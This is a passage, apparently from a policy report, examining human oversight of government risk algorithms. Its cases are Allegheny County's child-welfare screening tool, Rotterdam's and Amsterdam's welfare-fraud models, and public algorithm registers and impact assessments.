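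Some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. Screeners' overrides made the tool safer, but they were guessing at how it worked. They also thought that the county discounted their feedback, so they had little hope of getting the tool changed.

The rules add to the pressure by requiring supervisors to write down their reasons when they dismiss a high-risk report, but not when they accept the default. The records therefore contain reasons for departing from the tool but little about agreeing with it, which is where automation bias would occur. If a child is hurt after a dismissal, anyone can find the supervisor's reasons, but if a supervisor accepts the default and investigators visit a family needlessly, there are no reasons on file to examine. A cautious supervisor could easily conclude that it is safer to agree with the tool.

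### The county's reply and later findings

In its 2024 review, the county interpreted these studies favourably. It said that staff used the tool prudently, without letting it override their own judgement, and that decisions improved. It attributed much of the remaining controversy to misunderstandings of what the tool does. It also promised better training, a clearer display of risk, and individual feedback to screeners on which of their overrides helped or did harm.

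The county commissioned a Stanford team to evaluate the tool. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), which summarizes the evaluation's second phase, reports that staff became less likely to investigate low-risk children and substantially more likely to investigate high-risk ones. It also reports that the racial gap shrank by 32% for investigations and 92% for opened cases, and disappeared for removals within six months. Only the result for opened cases was statistically significant. The county introduced the tool alongside other changes in policy and practice, so the tool may not account for the whole effect.

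Rittenhouse and colleagues have since published the most detailed study. They compared almost 80,000 discretionary reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Reports about Black children had been about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. The 2023 working paper had estimated a 73% reduction in the removal gap, and the county's documents use that figure.

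Most of the effect was in high-risk reports, where the default applied. Decisions also varied less between screeners. Unnecessary investigations and missed cases, judged by later removals, became less common for both Black and white children. These results are encouraging, though Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool and Putnam-Hornstein was a member. The 3.3 points are also hard to reconcile with the tiny change in Stapleton and colleagues' figures. The two studies cover different years, and one counts reports while the other counts children.

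Critics still objected to what the model measures. The ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found that its design choices amounted to policy decisions, according to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. Their examples included judging people by their associates and giving families no way to amend old data. They also objected to the model's use of behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability.

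Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of the Hackney family, alleging unlawful discrimination against disabled people. She filed or assisted with similar claims for two other families, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*. A screener can override an individual score but cannot stop the model from using behavioural health records. The department and its modellers make that choice, and more careful screening would not hold anyone accountable for it.

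### Experiments on reviewers

The Allegheny studies compare different periods or different scores, so other changes could explain some of the results. In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided this problem by randomly varying whether child-welfare workers in Larimer County, Colorado, could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Grimon and Mills suggest that it gave workers a benchmark to use in place of a stereotype. Only 4% of the children in contact with the county's system were Black, so the result on race comes from a small group. An earlier version of the study also found that access to the score reduced hospital visits for child injuries, perhaps because it freed workers to concentrate on other parts of the allegation.

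Another randomised trial in Colorado, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, found that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. The tool cut the time staff spent on each report by about 5%, according to Allegheny County's review.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model gave too much weight to the past and did not account for the family's circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but did not oppose the tool on principle. Experienced staff who talk a case through are evidently hard to sway, which helps protect families from inaccurate scores but limits how much a city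 gains when the scores are accurate.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias in three laboratory-style experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers' employment after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that gave reason to doubt it. Neither the 605 participants in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. In the second, participants were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

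The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may weaken as memories of the scandal fade.

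Their test shows only that people did not trust an algorithm more than an expert. They could still have trusted both too much. The test would not detect a reviewer who approves every recommendation, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School found much stronger reliance in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a 2026 preprint. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Paying people for correct answers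 and giving them immediate feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect.

The participants were not officials deciding about real families, and they could check a puzzle's answer only against their own reasoning. An Allegheny screener has heard the call and can open the family's records. The form of the advice probably matters too. A score of 17 comes without an argument, but a chatbot writes a fluent explanation that may make readers feel they have already done the reasoning themselves. The reassuring evidence from Allegheny is therefore of little use for judging how well officials check text from chatbots, which are now the main way many cities use AI.

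### A reviewer with 200 files

In a hypothetical example of imperfect review, a tool recommends a decision in each of 200 files and is wrong in 10. A reviewer reads every file, catches 3 of the errors, approves the other 7 wrong recommendations, and leaves the 190 correct ones unchanged.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 190 | 193 |
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 7 |
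| Share correct | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| Wrong decisions with an official's signature | 0 | 7 |

The review is worth having, especially for the three people it helped, but it catches only 30% of the errors. If the reviewer also overturns three correct recommendations, there is no net gain. The department can still truthfully report that a named official approved every decision.

The override rate is 3 in 200, or 1.5%, and a manager could not tell from this number whether the review is any good. The rate would be the same if the tool made only 3 errors and the reviewer caught them all, or if it made 50 and an inattentive reviewer caught only 3.

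Finding the errors a reviewer missed requires checking the files the reviewer left unchanged. Of these 197 files, 7 are wrong. If a second official re-examines 20 at random, there is about a 47% chance that the sample contains none of the 7. With 60 files, the chance falls to about 7.5%. City officials who audit only a few files each month could easily believe for years that the reviewer is catching every error.

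Time limits how carefully a reviewer can check each file. If a proper check takes half an hour, 200 files need 100 hours. A reviewer with one 40-hour week can spend 12 minutes on each file and will have to rely on the recommendation for whatever they can't check in that time. Skimming the files that look easy to save time for the hard ones would help only if the errors are in the files that look hard.

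### Oversight that protects the tool

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and government, thinks such arrangements can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, so the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. He argues that it also shifts responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to frontline officials.

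The example of the 200 files shows how this could happen. Without a reviewer, the council would have to decide whether it can accept a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. But if officials can say that a person checks each file, councillors may well assume that the review corrects all ten errors. Seven of them remain, and the council has approved a tool it might have rejected if it had known this.

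Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this justification before the agency could go ahead. Many cities would struggle to produce the evidence.

Allegheny is the best counterexample to the claim that people cannot oversee an algorithm. Its staff often overrode the tool, and they did better than the displayed score when that score was wrong. The county also consulted the community and commissioned an ethical review while developing the tool. But the evidence on how screeners would treat the scores came from real cases, when the tool was already affecting families. Green's rule would have required some of that evidence before the tool was used, perhaps from a trial in which screeners decided old cases with and without a score.

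In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When something goes wrong, people blame the operator, who may have had little control over what the system did, and this protects the system. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

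The reviewer in the example is in that position. If one of the seven errors harms someone, the file will contain the reviewer's signature but probably no mention of the modeller who chose the inputs or the manager who allowed 12 minutes per file. The reviewer signed the file and missed the error, so some blame is fair. But disciplining the reviewer leaves the tool and the workload unchanged, and the next reviewer will miss about as many errors.

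Named sign-off is still useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who expected to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. The remedy for a moral crumple zone is to keep the reviewer accountable and also require sign-off from whoever approved the default, the model and the staffing.

### When review works

The evidence from Allegheny suggests several conditions for useful review, the first of which is time. De-Arteaga and colleagues say staff had enough time to inspect the original data, even though the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. They also cite studies in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased reliance on automated advice. A city should therefore set the number of files per reviewer before it calculates the savings from a tool.

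Reviewers also need information that did not pass through the model. When the faulty software recorded a family's history as zero, the correct history was still in the data warehouse, and the screener also had the caller's account. A screener who saw only a summary generated from the same faulty inputs would have had nothing to contradict the score. The same problem arises when an official checks an AI summary of a consultation without access to the responses, or a fraud score without the applicant's documents.

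Officials need to be able to use their authority to depart from the tool in practice, as well as hold it formally. Allegheny's supervisors did use it. Requiring a written justification is a sensible safeguard when a dismissal could leave a child in danger, but decisions to investigate should face a similar check. The county could ask supervisors for a one-sentence explanation of a random share of the investigations they accept by default. This would take little effort and would show whether they had considered the alternative.

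Allegheny was weakest on feedback. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that after screeners made a recommendation, they did not learn what happened to the family, whether or not investigators visited. Screeners therefore could not know whether their overrides had been wise, and had little chance to improve. The feedback that the county promised in 2024 would address this.

Giving screeners good feedback on their overrides will be difficult, because nobody learns what an investigation would have found in a family the county didn't investigate. If the county judges overrides by whether a court later removed the child, it will teach screeners to predict removals, which the model already does. Screeners would then agree with the tool more often and be less likely to catch cases where it misses something. Feedback from the investigator who visited the home would be slower and less tidy, but more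 useful.

Experience may be the condition that declines fastest. The screeners who coped with the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017 had learned the job without a tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would do as well. The tool is now more than ten years old, so that question applies to a growing share of the staff. The county could test this during training by giving new screeners cases with deliberately wrong scores, since a missed error would harm nobody if the cases were already closed.

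## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare-fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, tried it on real applicants and then abandoned it. City officials wanted to avoid the mistakes of earlier Dutch systems, of which Rotterdam's is the best documented. People outside the city government could object to Smart Check while officials were still building it, whereas Allegheny County's screeners worked with a tool that the county had already adopted.

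### Rotterdam's risk scores

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a model from the consulting firm Accenture to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model gave each recipient a risk score. In an average year, officials picked the people with the highest scores, about 1,000 in all, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model in a joint project with the magazine WIRED.

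*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which the Pulitzer Center also published, describes the model's 315 inputs. They included age, gender, the length of a person's last relationship and 54 subjective judgements by caseworkers. One input recorded whether a caseworker had written a general comment. The software turned any comment into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score. The caseworkers' manual did not mention this, so caseworkers were unknowingly helping to decide who would be investigated.

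The reporters showed how ordinary facts could raise a person's risk ranking. A higher number meant more risk, and anyone above 27,000 might face investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th. Being a woman instead would add 4,542 places, having two children 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes would bring the ranking to 28,717, above the 27,000 threshold, although none of them is evidence of fraud.

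Part of the problem was the training data, which covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. Only 52 were under 27, compared with about 880 if the data had matched the city's welfare population. Yet being young raised a person's score more than any other factor. The data also did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. By some measures in the city's own evaluation, the model did little better than picking people at random.

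Parents were slightly more than twice as likely as others to be placed in the high-risk group, and people who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely. The city would not release data showing whether these groups broke the rules more often, so the reporters could show that the model selected people unequally, but not how much of the difference reflected real violations.

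*Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), an April 2021 report by Rotterdam's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms. The auditors could not trace which ethical choices officials had made in the fraud model, and recipients could not find out what part it had played when the city called them in. The auditors also warned that an input for low literacy could act as a proxy for a characteristic such as ethnicity. The city accepted all six of their recommendations. The trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) went further, asking the council in a letter to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be lawful. Rotterdam suspended the model late that year.

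Many people answered questions about the model, but none answered fully. Accenture said it had delivered a "startup model" and handed it over when its contract ended in 2018. The national government told parliament that Rotterdam should respond first, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). The Rotterdam politician Richard Moti insisted in 2021 that there was "no bias in both the input and output", although the city's tests had found some groups overrepresented among its high-risk cases. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, answered reporters' questions, but said the city did not know what a 0 meant in the native-language field, where half the people in the data had that value.

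De Rotte said the city had chosen to give the reporters "maximum insight". It was the only one of dozens of cities to share its code, but it released the model only when it faced possible court action. Officials also sent the reporters some key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). By then the model had been out of use for more than a year.

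### What Smart Check was meant to do

Amsterdam also had a poor record, having used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors for fraud. The fullest account of the scorecard's replacement is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center also published.

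When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The Smart Check model would take over the caseworker's first decision about whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

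Officials still made the later decisions. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city wrote that one employee would check whether a flagged application really needed investigating, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also planned training against automation bias.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so people can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An official could explain a Smart Check score far better than anyone could explain a score in Rotterdam. But someone still had to decide what the score should predict and what score was too high.

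### Four choices made before a caseworker saw a file

The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned from 3,400 past investigations, so its predictions depended on the judgement of earlier investigators. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model would have learned that bias.

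The city then had to define fairness. It wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure that. Lighthouse published the original model's results on four of these measures.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | What share of all applicants does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
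| False positive rate | Of those who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and on everyone else by the others. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm, so each group should bear an equal part of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it gave too much weight to the model's efficiency.

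This choice is defensible, but a model that is fair by this measure can still be more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant who needs no investigation than a Dutch one. The table's figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed no investigation. If the false positive share were exactly 15% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 15 of every 53 Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, or 28%, and 15 of every 40 such non-Dutch applicants, or 37%.

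Equalising the false positive rate would fix that but make some other measure worse. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no adjustment of an imperfect model can satisfy every definition of fairness. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides which people will be affected more by the model's mistakes. This is discretion in Davis's sense, because several courses were open and the choice between them could not be settled mathematically. It also affects thousands of applicants, far more than a caseworker's judgement of a single application.

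The city also had to decide which groups to compare. In May 2022 its analysts ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

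The analysts corrected the model by reweighting the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigating and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The difference between the two groups almost vanished. But they corrected only for nationality, and the difference between men and women remained. Lighthouse also found that parents fared worse relative to other applicants than they had before the reweighting. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

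Finally, someone set the threshold at 0.56, and the model flagged every application that scored higher. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applications. If 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and the score works as a probability in an evenly split training set, then a score of 0.56 means only about a 9% chance that an ordinary application deserves investigation. Lighthouse also concluded that the threshold was probably too low. A higher one would have sent fewer people to investigators without any change to the model.

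| Choice | Who made it | What the register entry disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as worth investigating | Earlier investigators, whose findings the project team used | That the city trained the model on historical data, but not the doubts about the labels |
| Fairness measure | City officials | Only that the model treated groups "more equally" |
| Groups to correct for | Project team | That the city had tested characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality, but not which it had corrected |
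| Threshold | Project team | Nothing |

The reporters could see much more than the register entry showed because they filed a records request in early 2023, and the city complied at once. It later ran their tests on applicants' data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Amsterdam was very open with people who knew what to ask for, but an applicant who read the register would have learned what data the model used and nothing about the choices that determined how many people it flagged or how its mistakes were distributed among applicants. Neither the entry nor Lighthouse's analysis names an official who signed off on the fairness measure or the threshold.

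### The objections

In autumn 2021, the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s. Two more meetings did not change the members' minds, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop.

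Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, summarises their reasons. They thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, and they objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. They also considered the idea disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the city would process the personal data of 1,600 applicants to find about 48 cases of fraud.

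The team removed age and some other variables and continued, with approval from the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because its members were so afraid of another scandal. He may be right, but the people most likely to be investigated had clearly said no, and the city treated their answer as advice on which variables to include.

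The Participation Council gave its advice two months before the first test showed heavy bias against migrants, and it had stopped taking part by the time of that result. So nobody representing welfare recipients had a say in the reweighting, which determined for whom the city tried to reduce wrongful investigations.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw the later version of the model. He warned that correcting for bias against migrants as a group could leave migrant women worse off, and that correcting for bias against migrant women could leave those in certain postcodes worse off, with each bias harder to detect than the last. His main objection, which no bias test could settle, was that a city should not use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents will do.

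Elected councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. By then the city had worked on the model for more than three years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the reporters that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

### The pilot and the alderman's decision

During the pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot began in April 2023 according to the city's documents, or in June according to Lighthouse, and was over by the end of the summer. This time, an applicant the model flagged could be investigated.

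The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and those it flagged were hardly any more likely to need investigating. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's less favourable conclusion about performance is more convincing because Lighthouse published the underlying totals, which came from the city. However, Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

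The city had good reason to be unsure whether the model was biased. The pilot gave serious grounds for concern, but it was too small to prove that the model discriminated or that it did not. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women alike. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men and the rate for women was again 22% higher, the chance would be closer to one in thirty.

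De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. De Zwart recommended in early November that the city stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council he had decided to end the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it. Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation, and in April 2024 the council agreed with his decision.

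### Why the city stopped

The city changed Smart Check's list of variables after welfare recipients objected and de Zwart gave his first warnings, but it still built the model, tested it and used it on real people. It dropped the model because the pilot went poorly, and would very probably have kept it if the pilot had gone well. De Koning said the team could continue after the reweighting "because it was fair", and the city had already promised in the register entry that the model would get better results than caseworkers.

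But poor results do not always stop a city. Rotterdam also knew that its model singled out certain groups, yet it removed only some proxies and kept using the scores until after the auditors had published their report. In Amsterdam, openness beforehand did little to dissuade the city from trying Smart Check. But it meant that councillors, welfare recipients and reporters all knew about the pilot and were waiting for the results, so the alderman could not easily have carried on after the trial went badly. The recent childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the national government, must have made carrying on harder still.

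Making a project visible before decisions are made should achieve more than this. The Participation Council could only advise, and the city council, which could have rejected the project, learned of it too late to influence the design. If councillors had voted in 2021 on whether to score welfare applicants at all, the Participation Council's advice would have gone to people who could act on it.

### A safeguard that worked, or a question to refuse

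On one view, Amsterdam did what a responsible city should. It tested a promising idea, compared the model with its own caseworkers, published more than almost any other government and stopped when the idea failed. Rotterdam, by contrast, used a far worse model for about four years. Amsterdam put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but nobody kept an exact count.

De Zwart and the Participation Council think the city should never have started. De Zwart said it had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". IJmker pointed out that the money could have paid for staff to talk to residents. She also thought the many protocols had obscured political questions the city had never settled, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare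 but never apply. Better procedures might not have won recipients over, either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in such systems and did not change their basic opposition.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is instead uneasy that by stopping, the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. He called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

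Berkers has a strong point, but it supports correcting the caseworkers, not necessarily replacing them. The critics are right that the city should have decided first whether to profile applicants at all, because the answer did not depend on the model's accuracy. A council needs evidence about accuracy and bias only if it accepts profiling in principle. For such a council the trial was useful, because the early tests had suggested that the model was about 20% more accurate than caseworkers and no longer biased against migrants.

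The city could have obtained much of that evidence without investigating anyone because of an unproven model. It could have let caseworkers screen the 1,600 applications as usual, scored the same applications with the model in the background, and asked experts to review the cases where the two disagreed. That would have taken staff time, but it would have let the city compare the model with its caseworkers directly.

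### What the cities have done since

Rotterdam adopted rules for governing its algorithms in 2022. That August, an outside Algorithm Advisory Council with members from universities began work, according to Gemeente Rotterdam. Gemeente Rotterdam's own evaluation in July 2023 found that the basics were in place but officials still did too little to re-examine algorithms already in use. The Court of Audit's second investigation was considerably milder than its first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*. In May 2024, the city council adopted DENK Rotterdam's motion on welfare checks, *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), which stated that algorithms had wrongly selected people and that this had increased distrust of government. The city then revised its rules, partly to take account of the auditors' advice and the European Union's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam,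 2025).

Bodaar said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, but the city had already abolished its Participation Council in January 2024. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), says that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The city executive had proposed the abolition on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, though there is no evidence that the two were connected. The rules for a successor body bar former members of the Participation Council from joining it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the new council began without anyone who had argued with officials about Smart Check.

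Gemeente Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the project to other officials as an example of involving residents. It credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop. The guidelines also describe a newer panel of residents who took part throughout the development of software that recognises objects in public spaces.

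The city has been slower to deal with the bias it found among its caseworkers. In 2024, officials at Gemeente Amsterdam drafted a letter telling the council how the welfare department prevents bias. The draft says that a person always decides on an application and a second person checks the decision. It also promises lower fines and less emphasis on control. It doesn't mention what the Smart Check tests revealed about caseworkers, and has only a note to consider adding a reference to the pilot. The city also promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

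## Public registers, impact assessments and audits

Residents of Amsterdam could read about Smart Check in an algorithm register, a published list of the automated systems a public body uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of Canada's federal register. Some governments also make officials complete an impact assessment before using a system, and auditors may check afterwards what the officials did.

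Helsinki's register lists each system's purpose and the officials who oversee it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026). The systems include a parking and streets bot, a chatbot for rental housing and a virtual library assistant. In October 2026 the city told its services to disclose any AI that affects a customer's service or the processing of a case. A resident who gets a wrong answer about parking can therefore find out that it came from software and whom to ask.

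### What an entry contains

An entry from New York City covers a system with much more at stake. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) carries out about 50,000 child-protection investigations a year, but its quality reviewers have time to check only about 3,000. Since 2018, a model has ranked open investigations by how likely investigators are to substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The reviewers check the highest-ranked cases for gaps in documentation or practice and ask the field office to fix them. The table is based on the model's entry in the city's latest annual list, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

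| Topic | What ACS disclosed | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing investigations for an extra quality review | Who decided that the model should predict substantiated abuse |
| Data | ACS records from 2012 to 2022, including earlier investigations and time in foster care | The full list of inputs and how much each one counts |
| Testing | The agency tested the model on 205,241 observations | How well the model did |
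| Human oversight | "Informative", the lowest of the city's four levels of autonomy; reviewers and investigators never see the scores | Whether staff ever depart from the ranking |
| Responsible contact | Division of Policy, Planning, and Analysis | The name of an official who answers for the model |

This is a good entry for a list of this kind. A parent can learn from it that the ranking leads only to an extra check and does not determine what services a family gets. Hiding the scores is also a sensible protection against automation bias.

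The label "informative" is less convincing. The city uses it for tools whose output an employee "uses or disregards" at will. The reviewers never see the scores, so only the person who draws up the list could disregard them. Nothing in the entry indicates that anyone does. The choice of 3,000 families probably depends almost entirely on the model and the people who built it.

### One entry for 50,000 cases

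Suppose the reviewers pick one mother's case and notice that the investigator never spoke to her son's teacher. The field office sends the investigator back, the teacher mentions some bruises, and the agency keeps the case open for months. The mother wants to know who decided to look at her family again.

She cannot find out from the register entry, because ACS wrote one text for all 50,000 investigations and it contains nothing specific to any one family. It leaves out her score, her rank and the records that produced them. It doesn't show which version of the model scored her, although ACS retrained the model in 2025 and extended it to more kinds of case. It also doesn't name the person who put her on the list or the one who sent the investigator back. Every statement in the entry would still be true if a clerk had typed another family's foster-care history into her file, so the entry can't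 help her find such a mistake.

She would need a decision record for her own case, with the date, the model version, the score and its inputs, the name of whoever selected the case, the gap the reviewer found, and the investigator's reasons for what followed. Some of this may well exist in ACS's files, but it doesn't belong in a public register because it concerns a child.

A decision record would not be enough on its own either. The mother could not tell from her own file whether the model selects families like hers unusually often. Nor could she tell that someone had chosen to predict substantiated abuse instead of, say, injuries. A council deciding whether the city should use the model needs the record of the system, while a parent or a judge examining one case needs the record of the decision. Even Deelstra's parameter register for planning models would describe settings that apply to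 every case, not explain what happened in a particular one. ACS could easily connect the two records by noting the model version in each case file.

### Systems missing from the registers

In 2021 the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen criticised city registers because they were often voluntary and left out policing and fraud detection. If agencies can choose what to publish, they can list a parking chatbot and omit a system that helps decide whom to investigate. Residents who read such a list may conclude that their city uses AI only for harmless tasks.

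The criticism is less true than it was. Amsterdam listed its fraud model, Smart Check. Canada's federal register includes a tool that flags high-risk travellers at the border and another that looks for fraudulent transactions at the tax agency. A New York City law requires agencies to report their tools, and for 2025 the police department listed three and the Department of Social Services five.

Still, three is a small number for the largest police force in the United States. The law bars disclosing information that would endanger safety or interfere with investigations, according to *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, an unreviewed, machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. There are good reasons for such an exemption, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know whether the list is complete.

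A government can also effectively omit a system from a register by listing it under a name nobody recognises. Das and colleagues searched Canada's register for Chinook, a widely criticised tool that immigration officials use in processing visa applications. They found no system of that name and could not tell whether the department had omitted it or called it something else.

What a register covers also depends on how it defines a reportable tool. New York agencies must report a tool only if it uses AI or a similar method, helps to make decisions about policy, and materially affects the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. That sensibly excludes a chatbot used only to tidy up emails. But an employee who asks the same chatbot to draft a fee schedule, as Kingsland's city manager did, is using it to help make policy, and the agency may not know.

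### Canada's assessment before use

A register usually describes systems that officials have already decided to build or buy. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019 for federal departments, applies earlier. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system and its effects on people's rights and interests. The answers give the system an impact level from I to IV. In the original version of the directive, each level brought the following requirements:

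| Level | Expected effect | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Software may | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Software may | No special approval |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high; permanent | A person | The Treasury Board |

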